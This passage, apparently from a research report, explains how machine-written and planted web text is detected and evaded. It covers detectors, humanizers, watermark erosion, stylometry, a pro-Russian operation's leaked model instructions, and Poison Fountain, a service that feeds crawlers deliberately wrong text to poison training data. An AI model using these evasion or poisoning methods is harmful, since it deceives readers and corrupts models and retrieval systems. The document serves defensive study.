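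Detectors also disagree on published text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, a 2025 study, used an older version of Pangram to pick 500 newspaper articles it labelled as AI and 500 it labelled as human. GPTZero gave 88.2% of them the same label. In 108 of the 118 disagreements, only Pangram had labelled the article as AI.

### Rewriting, short texts and new models

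Rewriting affects likelihood-based detectors and trained classifiers differently. Shill and Nandi tested nine openly available detectors on machine-written text before and after automatic paraphrasing, and again after a program replaced about a fifth of the words with synonyms. The table gives the share of machine-written texts that five of the detectors caught, with thresholds set to flag 1% of unaltered human texts.

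| Detector | Type | Original | Paraphrased | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | Likelihood-based | 74% | 68% | 30% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Likelihood-based | 69% | 59% | 22% |
| Average log-rank | Likelihood-based | 23% | 7% | 9% |
| RADAR | Trained | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| RoBERTa classifier | Trained | 23% | 19% | 17% |

Synonym substitution greatly weakens likelihood-based detectors because the substitutes are usually less probable than the model's original words. The two trained classifiers' detection rates fell less, but these classifiers date from 2023 and caught under a quarter of the texts even before the substitutions. Paraphrasing raised the AUROC of Binoculars from 0.854 to 0.935, even though Binoculars caught fewer texts at the fixed threshold. Reporting only the AUROC would have hidden that drop.

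Commercial "humanizers", programs that rewrite machine text to evade detectors, have been more effective against trained classifiers. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran one on research abstracts that a model had rewritten. Pangram 3.2 caught more than 80% of the abstracts before humanizing, but Pangram and GPTZero each caught 4% or fewer afterwards. The team did not check whether the abstracts kept their scientific meaning, which matters to an attacker who needs a particular claim to survive. Pangram has since replaced that version, and the company reports 98.83% detection across 13 humanizers for Pangram 4 (The Decoder, 2026).

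Rewording a text does less to hide who came up with its ideas. Desai and colleagues also asked models to judge where a text's ideas came from. When people had written stories in their own words from a model's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas to a machine 98% of the time, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon did so only 30% of the time.

Short texts are a more basic problem, especially for planted comments. When Shill and Nandi cut texts to 50 words, Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 72% to 32%, and RADAR flagged 61% of the human-written texts as machine-written. Pangram doesn't accept texts shorter than 50 words because its classifier needs context, according to its engineer Masrour. The planted comments that Graf and colleagues studied averaged 37.5 words. A defender could score the whole page instead, but the score would mostly reflect text that other people wrote.

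A detector that once worked can also fail on text from new models. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) describes a method, built around Binoculars in 2025, that recognised nearly all the test sites He and Govindan had made with the AI site builder of Wix, a web-hosting company. After Wix overhauled its builder in September 2026, the same method recognised none of 67 new sites. It recognised all of them when Pangram replaced Binoculars, but classifying 100,000 sites with Pangram would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 with Binoculars.

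### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that the generator adds to its text so that a checker can recognise it later. In one widely studied design, the generator uses a secret key and the preceding word to divide its vocabulary into two halves, called green and red. The division looks random and changes from word to word. Before picking each word, the generator slightly raises the probabilities of the green words. This often changes the choice when several words would fit, but rarely when only one would, as in the second half of a famous name.

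A checker with the key can reconstruct each division and count the green words. In ordinary text, about half the words are green by chance. For a text of T words with g green ones, the checker calculates

z = (g − T/2) / (√T / 2),

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance. If 140 of 200 words are green, z is 5.7, and ordinary text would score that high less than once in 100 million times. A checker might set its threshold at 4, which ordinary text passes about once in 30,000 times. The false-positive rate comes from a calculation here, so the checker doesn't need a sample of human writing to set it.

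Rewriting weakens the pattern quickly. Whether a word is green depends on the word before it, so replacing one word can disturb two positions. If synonyms replace a random fifth of the words, about 64% of neighbouring pairs remain intact. The expected number of green words in the 200-word example falls from 140 to about 126, and z falls to 3.6, just below the threshold. A paraphrase that preserves only a fifth of the pairs lowers z to 1.1, which could easily occur by chance. The signal is also weaker in shorter texts, and an unedited 37-word comment with the original proportion of green words would reach a z of only 2.4.

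Watermarking also needs the cooperation of whoever runs the generator because, as Basani and Chen note, it requires access to the model's internals. An attacker can avoid it by using a model without a watermark, such as one running on their own computer. Honest users of a watermarking chatbot would also publish watermarked text, so a watermark shows only that the chatbot wrote the text.

### How much of the web is machine-written

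Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that 24% of pages in the last snapshot contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

Counting flagged pages would give the wrong answer, because detectors raise false alarms and miss machine text. The basic correction is

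true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate).

If a detector flags 25% of pages, catches 72.5% of machine-written ones and wrongly flags 4.5% of human ones, the true machine-written share is about 30%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate statistical model based on the same idea. They estimated separate false-positive rates for different languages, text lengths and types of site, using the pages archived before 2022. They took detection rates from labelled test collections, and their final interval, 22.9% to 24.4%, includes the uncertainty in both sets of rates.

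The detection rate is the weaker part of the correction, because much of the labelled text came from older models. The team ran two detectors, the open Pangram classifier and Binoculars, but Binoculars flagged human and machine-written web pages at almost the same rate. The estimate therefore relies mainly on Pangram.

Binoculars' false alarms were independent of the other detector's, as combining the two signals requires. Among 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, both detectors flagged the same 5,278, close to the 5,422 expected if their false alarms were unrelated. But even an independent flag adds no evidence if it is equally common on both kinds of page.

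The share varied widely around the 24% average. It was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% on .com addresses but 5.8% on .gov and 6.1% on .edu. The estimate excludes pages with fewer than 500 characters of text and most large social media platforms.

He and Govindan counted websites whose informational prose was mostly machine-written. They took 15 pages from each site, removed menus and repeated passages, and scored the rest with Binoculars. They then used a simple classifier to label each site based on the spread of its page scores. They trained the classifier on sites archived in 2014 and on copies of such sites in which a language model had replaced the main text.

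Using 15 pages per site instead of one reduced the share of human-written sites the method wrongly flagged from 0.70% to 0.12%, and the share of machine-written sites it missed from 15.2% to 1.5%.

Among sites that first appeared in the sample in late 2022, 2.0% were mostly machine-written. The figure reached 25.0% for the first half of 2025, then fell to 20.9% for early 2026. He and Govindan suspect that it fell because Binoculars can't recognise newer models, and they treat their figures as lower bounds. False alarms, at a rate of 0.12%, could explain very little of the total. Of the sites that Bing returned for 10,000 how-to searches in 2025, 13.6% were machine-written.

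### What a perfect detector would add

Suppose that a detector never makes a mistake about authorship, and that machines wrote all the planted text. In a million pages with 100 planted ones, the detector would flag all 100, along with every honest page that a machine wrote or edited. The table shows the result for three of the shares that Visokay and colleagues estimated.

| Type of page | Share machine-written or edited | Honest pages flagged | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a flagged page is planted |
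|---|---|---|---|---|
| .gov pages | 5.8% | 58,000 | 17 | 0.17% |
| All pages | 24% | 240,000 | 4.2 | 0.04% |
| English-only pages | 32.8% | 328,000 | 3.0 | 0.03% |

Across the web, a flag raises the odds that a page is planted from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,400, a likelihood ratio of about 4. The imperfect detector in the first section, which flagged 1% of honest texts, had a likelihood ratio of 90. If machine text keeps spreading at the recent rate, it will be on half of all pages by late 2029, and the web-wide ratio will fall to 2.

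The calculation overstates the detector's usefulness, because people write planted text too. If people wrote 20 of the 100 planted pages, a perfect authorship detector would miss all 20, and the ratio for all pages would fall to 3.3. A detector that ignored light machine editing would flag fewer honest pages, but it would also miss planted text that a person drafted and a model polished.

### Where authorship is still useful evidence

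Machine authorship is stronger evidence of planting where honest text is rarely machine-written. In a forum that bans machine text, perhaps 1% of honest posts break the rule. A perfect detector's flag would then have a likelihood ratio of up to 100, and moderators could remove the post without working out why somebody wrote it. The rule has to be clear about whether machine editing is allowed. When Karr and colleagues had a model polish abstracts from 2013 to 2015, Pangram 3.2 flagged 64% of the polished versions and none of the originals. Many forum posts are also too short to judge.

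An abrupt change within one site can also be informative, because the site's older pages provide a baseline. He and Govindan compared pages from before and after ChatGPT's release on 34,172 sites. The later pages looked markedly more machine-written on 14% of the sites, about 14 times as many as when the researchers shuffled the dates at random. But a change this common is only moderate evidence of planted text, because the likelihood ratio would be about 7 even if every site with planted text had changed this way.

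A change of subject after years of inactivity is more suspicious, since attackers can buy expired web addresses. CGS.org belonged to a nonprofit, the Center for Governmental Studies, in 1997, and later hosted generic blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. Among the mostly machine-written sites in the Bing results that existed before 2023, 13.7% had archived pages from before 2020 but none from 2020 to 2022, compared with 4.2% of other sites. These figures show that machine-written sites often reuse old addresses, but they don't measure how many of those sites carry planted text.

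## Writing style as evidence of a common origin

Detectors examine one text and estimate whether a machine wrote it. Stylometry, the measurement of writing habits, can also test whether several texts share an author or a production process. If a hotel has 200 good reviews under 200 names, it means little if a chatbot helped with some of them but much more if one person, or one program with a single set of instructions, wrote them all, because the names imply 200 separate guests.

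A stylistic link suggests planting only when the publishers claim to be separate. A common origin isn't suspicious in itself, since hundreds of newspapers print the same agency's reports, and the branches of a hotel chain may describe their rooms from one template.

### Burrows's Delta

Classical stylometry relies mainly on function words such as "the", "of" and "but". They reveal little about a text's subject, but their frequencies reflect how a writer habitually builds sentences and joins clauses, as *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) explains. Mosteller and Wallace used them to study the Federalist Papers, essays from the 1780s supporting the US Constitution. In 2002 John Burrows introduced Delta, which turns such frequencies into a distance between texts.

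An analyst first picks the most frequent words in a background collection, usually 50 to 500 of them, and counts how often each occurs per 1,000 words in every text. The analyst then converts each frequency to a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which it differs from the collection's average. Delta is the average gap between the z-scores of two texts, Q and A:

Δ = (|z₁(Q) − z₁(A)| + … + |zₙ(Q) − zₙ(A)|) / n

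This invented example uses five words to compare an unsigned article with the writing of two possible authors, A and B. The frequencies are per 1,000 words, and the last two columns give the differences between z-scores.

| Word | Collection average | Standard deviation | Unsigned article | Writer A | Writer B | Gap to A | Gap to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 8 | 68 | 66 | 52 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
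| of | 30 | 5 | 35 | 33 | 27 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| and | 28 | 4 | 24 | 26 | 30 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| to | 26 | 3 | 29 | 27.5 | 24.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| but | 5 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| **Delta** | | | | | | **0.53** | **1.92** |

The article uses "the" 68 times per 1,000 words, one standard deviation above average, so its z-score is 1.0. Writer A's z-score is 0.75, a difference of 0.25. Writer A has the lower Delta and is therefore the more likely author.

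The z-scores stop the most common words from dominating Delta. The article and writer A differ by 2 uses per 1,000 words for "the" and by only 1.5 for "but", yet "but" adds four times as much to Delta because writers vary less in how often they use it. The table also shows which words contribute most to Delta. *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (2026) develops this kind of breakdown more formally. Some analysts remove words whose frequency depends on the topic. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026), for example, leaves out pronouns and words that are missing from many of the texts.

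Delta always produces a nearest candidate, even when none of the candidates wrote the text. Converting Delta into a probability doesn't solve this. *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026) gives each candidate a weight of e^(−cΔ), with c set to 20, and divides by the total. In the example above, A would get a probability of over 99.9999999%, compared with 80% if c were set to 1. The certainty comes largely from the choice of c, and the probabilities would still add up to 100% if somebody else had written the article.

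According to *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* (2026), researchers regard attribution as broadly solved when there is plenty of text and the author is certainly among the candidates. It is harder when the author may not be among them, the genre changes or the texts are very short, and planted text often presents all of these difficulties. One way to handle an incomplete list of candidates is to add decoy writers and check whether the candidate's style is consistently closer to the disputed text than theirs. *Does Burrows' Delta really confirm that Rowling and Galbraith are the same* (2024) revisited the crime novels that J. K. Rowling published as Robert Galbraith. Some forms of Delta gave uncertain results, but the decoy method was correct on every text.

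Short texts are the biggest obstacle on the web. *Short Samples in Authorship Attribution* lowers the minimum sample from about 5,000 words to under 2,000, but only for texts with a clear authorial signal, and some novels in its tests did not match their authors at any length. A 250-word web page would contain "but" about once, and one more "but" would raise the frequency by 4 per 1,000 words. In the example, that moves the z-score by 2.7, which is more than the whole difference between writers A and B. Reaching 2,000 words would take more than 50 comments of the length Graf and colleagues studied, and combining them means assuming they have the same author.

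### From a distance to a likelihood ratio

Forensic scientists increasingly prefer reporting a likelihood ratio to naming the nearest candidate, but analysts who compare texts have been slower to do so. The ratio is the probability of the evidence if one person wrote both texts, divided by its probability if two people did. It depends on how similar the texts are and on how common that similarity is among other writers. For example, if two reviews both use "the" at the average rate, that is little evidence that one person wrote them, because most pairs of reviews are similar in this way.

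Most methods produce a score that still needs calibration, which means adjusting it so that the stated strength of the evidence matches how often the method is right. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, compare this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on 70% of the days with a 70% chance of rain. An analyst usually calibrates by collecting pairs of texts of known authorship, scoring them and fitting

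log likelihood ratio = α + β × score,

where α shifts the scores and β stretches or shrinks them.

Barlow and colleagues studied LambdaG, a method from *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024). LambdaG replaces words that reveal the topic with their parts of speech, so "the cow jumped over the moon" becomes "the N V over the N". It then measures how much better a model of the candidate's grammar predicts the disputed text than models built from other people's sentences do. The raw scores greatly overstate the strength of the evidence. A score of 4 should mean that the evidence is 10,000 times more probable under common authorship, but many scores fell between 50 and 100, and one exceeded 3,300. Barlow and colleagues attribute this to repetition, since LambdaG counts the tenth use of a favourite construction as fully new evidence. Multiplying the score by the share of words that occur only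 once corrected the problem about as well as the usual calibration, without requiring extra labelled texts.

The usual error measure, Cllr, penalises a method for being confidently wrong:

Cllr = ½ × [mean of log₂(1 + 1/LR) for same-author pairs + mean of log₂(1 + LR) for different-author pairs]

LR is the likelihood ratio. Lower Cllr values are better. A method that always outputs a ratio of 1, meaning no evidence either way, has a Cllr of 1, so a method with a Cllr above 1 is worse than no method. For a same-author pair, the penalty is 0.14 for a ratio of 10 and 3.46 for a ratio of one tenth.

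In the tests by Barlow and colleagues, error fell steeply as texts got longer. With about 9,500 tokens of email on each side, Cllr fell to 0.05 with their correction. With only 100 tokens of known text messages, it was above 0.9 for every version of the method. Error also varied with the kind of text. Ordinary calibration gave a Cllr of 0.22 on chat logs and 0.89 on academic papers, perhaps because formal conventions and editing leave less room for personal habits.

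A difference in topic between two texts can harm a comparison more than is apparent from the scores. *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* (2024) compared Amazon reviews of about 700 words each. Cllr was 0.53 when one review covered home and kitchen goods and the other electronics, but 0.78 when one covered beauty products and the other films. The study then kept the beauty and film pairs and changed the background and calibration data. The table splits the resulting Cllr into error from failing to separate same-author from different-author pairs and error from misstating the strength of the evidence.

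| Subjects in the background and calibration data | Loss from poor separation | Loss from poor calibration | Total Cllr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty and films | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| Groceries and phones | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| Any subjects | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| Home and electronics | 0.74 | 0.55 | 1.29 |

The method separated the pairs equally well each time, but the wrong calibration data made its likelihood ratios misleading. Calibrating on a broad mixture of subjects didn't fix this. A defender comparing suspicious pages would need pages of known origin on similar subjects, and these may be hard to find.

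Even a well-calibrated likelihood ratio is too weak for searching the whole web. A million pages form about 500 billion pairs. If one operation produced 100 of the pages, 4,950 of those pairs share that origin, so the odds that a random pair does are about 1 to 100 million. A ratio of 10,000 would raise them only to 1 to 10,000. Stylometry works better for testing a suspicion about a few dozen pages than for finding those pages.

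### When a model does the writing

When a language model writes a text, the writing habits in it come from the model, its instructions and any later editing, whereas classical stylometry assumes that they belong to a person. One operator can ask for 50 different voices, and thousands of unrelated people may publish text in the same chatbot's default voice.

Models have recognisable writing habits. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) trained classifiers to tell whether a product review was written by a person or by one of six models. The classifiers were right about 87% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing. They mostly confused two versions of GPT-5.2 with each other, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro with people. Some of the signal may be superficial, though. "Don't", "I've" and "you're" each appear twice among the most useful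 words, probably because some sources use straight apostrophes and others use curly ones, and web publishing software can change apostrophes automatically.

A shared model is weak evidence of a shared operator. If one popular model writes 30% of all machine-written pages, two pages from an operation that uses it will match in model, but an unrelated machine-written page will also match 30% of the time. The likelihood ratio is only about 3.3. Unusual instructions leave rarer traces, and a prompt template that an operator reuses on many sites can link those sites much more strongly.

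### The Propaganda Forensics study

In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) looked for such traces in Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation. The operation spreads fabricated or slanted news largely through CopyCop, a network of sites that imitate news outlets. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign online interference, and Insikt Group, the research arm of the security company Recorded Future, had already exposed the network's French sites.

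The team collected 2,646 articles from 84 of these sites, dated between December 2024 and December 2025. The articles averaged about 250 tokens. The sites were going offline during the collection, so the sample contains only what was still reachable. For comparison, the team used 2,385 articles from the same period by human journalists at 12 sources in the Ouest-France newspaper group, chosen for their similar subjects.

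The most direct evidence was text that the operators carelessly left in the articles. A language model searched the articles for leaked instructions and found traces on 50 of the 84 sites. It labelled 115 articles as containing comments on the task, such as a note that the original article did not mention President Macron. It labelled another 81 as containing a persona, typically an expert with 30 years' experience, and 42 as containing stray English. Together, these groups make up 9% of the articles.

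One article opened with a complete checklist, generated by the model, of its compliance with ten instructions. The instructions told it to extract an existing article, rewrite it in French in different words, and leave out references to other media. They also told it to condemn Macron, President Zelensky and Ukraine's military leadership, emphasise France's economic problems, and write favourably about Putin.

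Icard and colleagues then checked whether the rest of the collection fitted these instructions. Quotations appeared in 11% of sentences on average, compared with 32% in the newspapers, as expected from a rule against mentioning other media. On a scale from 0 to 1, the articles scored 0.55 for objectivity and the newspapers 0.74. The articles also grew more negative towards the end. Nearly 10% of them shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% in the newspapers. The team did not test whether the articles praised Putin or avoided adding new people.

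To identify the model, the team used RAIDAR, a method that assumes a language model changes machine-written text less than human-written text when asked to rewrite it. Seven models rewrote every article seven times. The team scored each rewrite as 1 minus the number of single-character edits divided by the length of the longer text, so 300 edits to a 1,000-character article give 0.70.

Insikt Group had named three models from Meta's Llama 3 family as likely sources. When rewriting the texts, all three changed the propaganda less than the newspaper articles, as predicted. But so did two models Insikt Group hadn't named, Mistral and the Mistral-based Zephyr, and the difference was largest for Mistral. Gemma changed the propaganda more than the articles, and Qwen showed no significant difference. The result is compatible with Llama 3 but doesn't single it out, and the operators may also have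 used a Mistral model. The rewriting took an average of 95.5 hours of GPU time per model.

The study gives no accuracy rate for attributing text to a model or to the campaign. Its statistical tests compare averages over thousands of articles. The difference between the two collections was highly significant but accounted for only about 2% of the relevant variation in rewriting scores, far too little to classify a single article. Nobody checked the leak detector against human labels. Some of its detections may be false positives, since one of the English snippets, an invitation to subscribe to the latest posts by email, is stock wording on blogs.

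The comparison also mixes several differences, because one collection is propaganda from imitation sites, probably machine-written, and the other is professional journalism written by people. Without honest machine-written news or human-written propaganda to compare, the study can't show which difference causes the gaps in quotation or tone. The leaks are much stronger evidence, because it is hard to find another explanation for a news article that opens with a report on how well it condemns Macron. But 34 of the sites showed no leaks, and an editor who read the articles before publication could have removed the rest. The study also started from a list of known propaganda sites, so it doesn't measure how well these traces would find new ones.

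### Disguising a style

Paraphrasing hides a model's style less well than one might expect. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) tested a detector built on a neural network that places texts by the same author close together, whatever their subject. They gave it 100 examples of unaltered machine text and compared it with two likelihood-based detectors on Reddit comments. The table gives their AUROCs.

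| Treatment of the machine text | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | Style detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Paraphrase by DIPPER, a model built for evasion | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o mini asked to imitate an author | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| TinyStyler, a style-transfer model | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

TinyStyler disguised the style best, but its output was easier for the likelihood-based detectors to recognise. In a separate test, training models to evade Fast-DetectGPT cut that detector's AUROC from 0.65 to 0.35, but the style detector's only from 0.97 to 0.96. The 100 examples gave the style detector an advantage, but a control detector that received the same examples and compared meaning instead of style averaged 0.73, so the examples alone don't explain the result.

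The machine text in the table came from three models, chosen at random for each comment, so mixing models didn't hide that a machine had written the comments. Mixing would probably do more to hide that one operator was behind them. Since Gupta and Ishihara's classifiers could tell most models apart, an operation that used three would tend to produce three smaller groups of texts that are harder to link to each other. Habits that come from the instructions, such as leaving out sources, should persist when the model changes, although neither study tested this.

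Imitating one particular person is harder for a model than varying its style. For each of 100 authors with an unusually consistent style, Gupta and Ishihara gave each model three of the author's reviews and asked for a new review on another subject. They tested the imitations with a neural style measure that separated human same-author pairs from different-author pairs with an AUROC of 0.96. It classified 32.5% of Gemini 3 Pro's imitations as the author's own, and at most 2.5% for each of the other five models.

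Gemini's success came largely from copying. Its reviews repeated whole sentences from the examples about 700 times under each type of prompt, compared with 58 repeats between the authors' own reviews, and an instruction not to copy barely reduced this. Authors with a less consistent style were harder to imitate, so the success rates might be lower for most people. But the rates might be higher with newer models or more elaborate prompts, since these models date from January 2026 or earlier and the prompts were simple. Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 experiment by Alperin and colleagues in which more elaborate attacks succeeded in impersonating an author up to 78% of the time.

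People who imitate a style by hand may overdo it. Jamie Starbuck, who impersonated his wife Debbie in writing, noticed that she used many semicolons and used even more himself. An analyst who looked only for semicolons would have taken his writing for hers. Barlow and colleagues discuss the case because LambdaG's raw score has the same flaw, since each additional semicolon raises the score in favor of Debbie as the author.

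None of these studies measured how human editing of machine text affects stylistic links, so the effects described here are only guesses. Correcting a few facts would leave most function words in place, but rewriting every sentence would replace many of them with the editor's own, which could link the texts to the editor instead of the model. Rewriting thousands of pages this way would be slow.

There is little direct evidence on how well models imitate a host site's style. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that models reproduced individual styles better in news and email than in blogs and forums, where writing is more informal and varied. This suggests planted text would blend in more easily on a news site than in a forum. The Storm-1516 sites imitated French newspapers, but their articles quoted far fewer people than real newspaper articles did. An operator could fix that by asking the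 model for more quotations, although each invented quotation would give a fact-checker something to check.

### How many texts an analyst needs

Rivera Soto and colleagues also built a stronger attack, a paraphraser trained both to imitate a chosen author and to evade detection. None of their nine detectors worked well against it on single comments. They then averaged each detector's scores over several texts and measured performance only at false-positive rates up to 1%. Five texts were enough to detect the model trained only to evade Fast-DetectGPT. The stronger attack was hard to detect on Reddit even with 50 texts, but five were enough on blogs, probably because the paraphraser had learned from Reddit's informal style.

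The attack took 5.6 seconds per text on one graphics processor, about ten times as long as the simpler method. At that speed, one processor could rewrite 190,000 comments, roughly the number needed for the comment-box attack in the first section, in about 12 days. Processing time therefore isn't much of an obstacle to large campaigns, though Rivera Soto and colleagues suggest it would limit them. Loss of meaning may be a bigger problem for an attacker, because a planted brand name or phone number has to survive exactly, and the rewritten texts had an average similarity to the originals of 0.85 on a scale where 1 means identical.

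Platforms such as Reddit and Amazon keep their users' full post histories, so five or 50 texts from one account are easy to collect. When a campaign uses a new name for every comment, the analyst needs another reason to group the texts, such as timing or hosting records, before testing their style. If the analyst picks 50 texts because they read alike, a test showing that their styles match adds no new evidence.

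## Checking the content for errors and contradictions

In 1440 Lorenzo Valla, an Italian priest and scholar of Latin, showed that the Donation of Constantine was a forgery. It was supposedly a decree from the early fourth century in which the emperor Constantine gave the pope authority over Rome and the western part of the empire. Supporters of the papacy had used it for centuries to back political claims. Valla didn't know who had written it, but he found things in the text that no emperor of that date could have written. The decree lists Constantinople among the great seats of the Church, although Constantine had not yet founded the city, and then contradicts itself by announcing a plan to build a city in his name. It also has him consulting his "satraps", a title for Persian governors, not Roman officials. Historians now think the decree dates from about the eighth century.

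A clear anachronism is much stronger evidence of forgery than style or fluency. Genuine documents almost never mention things that did not exist when they were written, so even one anachronism has a very large likelihood ratio. But this check works only if the forger makes such a mistake and the reader knows enough to notice it.

Software can look for similar mistakes by checking a text against itself, facts with known dates, reference works and the information stored in a language model. These checks would miss planted text that is true, such as the sentence about the kettle's design award.

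### Contradictions inside a text

Searching a text for internal contradictions requires no outside information. The usual tool is a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that estimates whether one passage follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) describes a poison detector that compares the first and second halves of each retrieved document this way. The detector combines the result with four other signals, such as phrases meant to override a model's instructions.

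Comparing halves can miss a contradiction between two neighbouring sentences. Comparing every sentence with every other would be more thorough, but a page of 50 sentences has 1,225 pairs. If the classifier wrongly reports a contradiction in one pair out of 1,000, and its errors are independent, about 71% of pages without planted text will produce at least one false alarm. These pages also contain real contradictions, because reporters quote people who disagree and encyclopedias describe theories before explaining why they failed.

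There is no particular reason to expect contradictions in a planted page that a model wrote around one false claim. Checking for them is better suited to a genuine document in which somebody has altered a claim, because the rest of the document still supports the original. Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *When Auditors Fabricate*. In each of a set of published papers, they misspelled a word, reversed a claim (changing "robust" to "fragile", for example) and inserted an absurd phrase such as "dolphin choir". They then asked Gemini 3.0 Pro, an earlier Google model, to find the changes. In the trials with at most seven papers at a time, it found nine of 12 absurd phrases but only six of 12 reversed claims. A difference that small could be due to chance, but missing half of the reversals is still a poor result.

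### Dated facts and reference works

Some errors in software documentation closely resemble the anachronisms Valla found. One machine-written page of programming advice referred to Python 3.20, which doesn't exist, and a checker could catch the mistake with a list of released versions. For most subjects, the checker needs facts with start and end dates. A checker that lists only current chief executives would wrongly flag a 2019 page that correctly names a previous one. If its list were a month old, it would also flag an accurate page about an appointment made yesterday.

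The forger Valla exposed was writing about a period some four centuries earlier and had many chances to introduce anachronisms. People who plant text today mostly write about the present, so they are likely to make this mistake only if they backdate a page or invent a history for something.

The simplest way to use a reference work is to look up whether the people and publications named in a text exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers, and estimates that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 references to works that don't exist. In June 2026 Techdirt described a site called News-USA Today that had quoted five experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, within two months. None of the five exists, which anyone could have found by checking a staff list.

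In both cases the most likely cause is careless use of a language model, not planting. The invented references appeared in many papers, with only a few in each, and most authors presumably failed to check what a chatbot gave them. An invented source is a good reason to distrust a page, but it only modestly raises the odds that somebody planted the page.

Checking what a text asserts is harder than checking that names exist. One approach uses a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a drug and the disease it treats. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* summarises a study in which Alber and colleagues used biomedical knowledge graphs to screen medical language models' answers for harmful claims. The filter caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and about four in five of the answers it flagged were harmful. If half of the answers in the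 test were harmful, the filter also flagged about a fifth of the harmless ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of only about 4.

Medicine is well suited to this kind of checking because experts have catalogued many established facts. Often the right reference is much narrower, such as the airline's own contact page for the fake customer-service numbers described in the first section.

### What a model already knows

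A language model can also compare a text with what it learned in training, without looking anything up. This sometimes works. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overview confidently presents made up disease as medical fact*, Google's search summary presented "Kyloren syndrome", a disease from a parody paper, as a real condition. ChatGPT's search identified the paper as satire. Perplexity's answer did not cite the paper, but it digressed into the psychological problems of Kylo Ren, a Star Wars character.

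A model's training data ends at a fixed date. If a country has elected a new president since then, a true report of the result conflicts with the training data, while a false report that the old president is still in office matches it. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, lists such conflicts among the situations where model-based detectors become unstable. If the training data contained planted text, the model may also confirm a claim it should reject.

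People build retrieval-augmented generation systems to supply facts that the model lacks or has wrong, so a filter that discarded every page contradicting the model's memory would also discard the corrections.

### An audit of Poison Fountain

Some of the best evidence on errors in real planted text concerns Poison Fountain, a service whose developer wants to spoil AI training data. When a crawler, a program that collects web pages, requests a page from a participating website, the site passes the request to Poison Fountain. The service responds with text or code that reads normally but contains deliberate mistakes, and it generates new material for every request.

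Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 2,000 responses in August 2026. Three researchers examined a random sample of 322 for four kinds of defect: a programming command that doesn't exist, a real command used wrongly, a false factual claim and broken logic. They found at least one defect in 219 of the 322, or 68.0%. The rate was 66.5% for code and 69.6% for text.

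Broken logic was the most common defect overall, and 41.8% of the text documents stated a false fact. One news item described a baseball game involving the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that doesn't exist. In one code sample, every command was real, but the instructions for a missing value and a present value were swapped. The page about Python 3.20 also came from this service.

The researchers found nothing wrong with the other 103 documents, so even a perfect check of the content would miss nearly a third of the output. They didn't audit honest documents, which contain errors too, so the 68.0% can't be turned into a likelihood ratio. They did run some automatic checks on both poisoned and real code, and the poisoned code looked slightly cleaner. In Poison Fountain's code, 3.0% of imports (references to outside code) led nowhere, compared with 10.0% in The Stack, a collection of real code.

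Only a little of the output is known to have reached a public archive. In the first six months of 2026, Common Crawl stored 14 documents from the service's own address. It could have stored more from participating websites, but it had no record of the one independent deployment the team identified. It also stored 550 distinct documents from two tarpits, which are programs that trap crawlers in endless mazes of generated pages. The team searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a public training set built from Common Crawl, and found one tarpit page.

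Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the cleaning pipelines of three public training datasets to test whether cleaning would remove the poison. The table shows the share of documents that remained after cleaning.

| Documents | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

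Poison Fountain's text survived the FineWeb and C4 filters more often than ordinary web pages did, mainly because most ordinary pages are not in English. Among pages that passed the language filter, 33.2% survived FineWeb and 46.8% survived C4.

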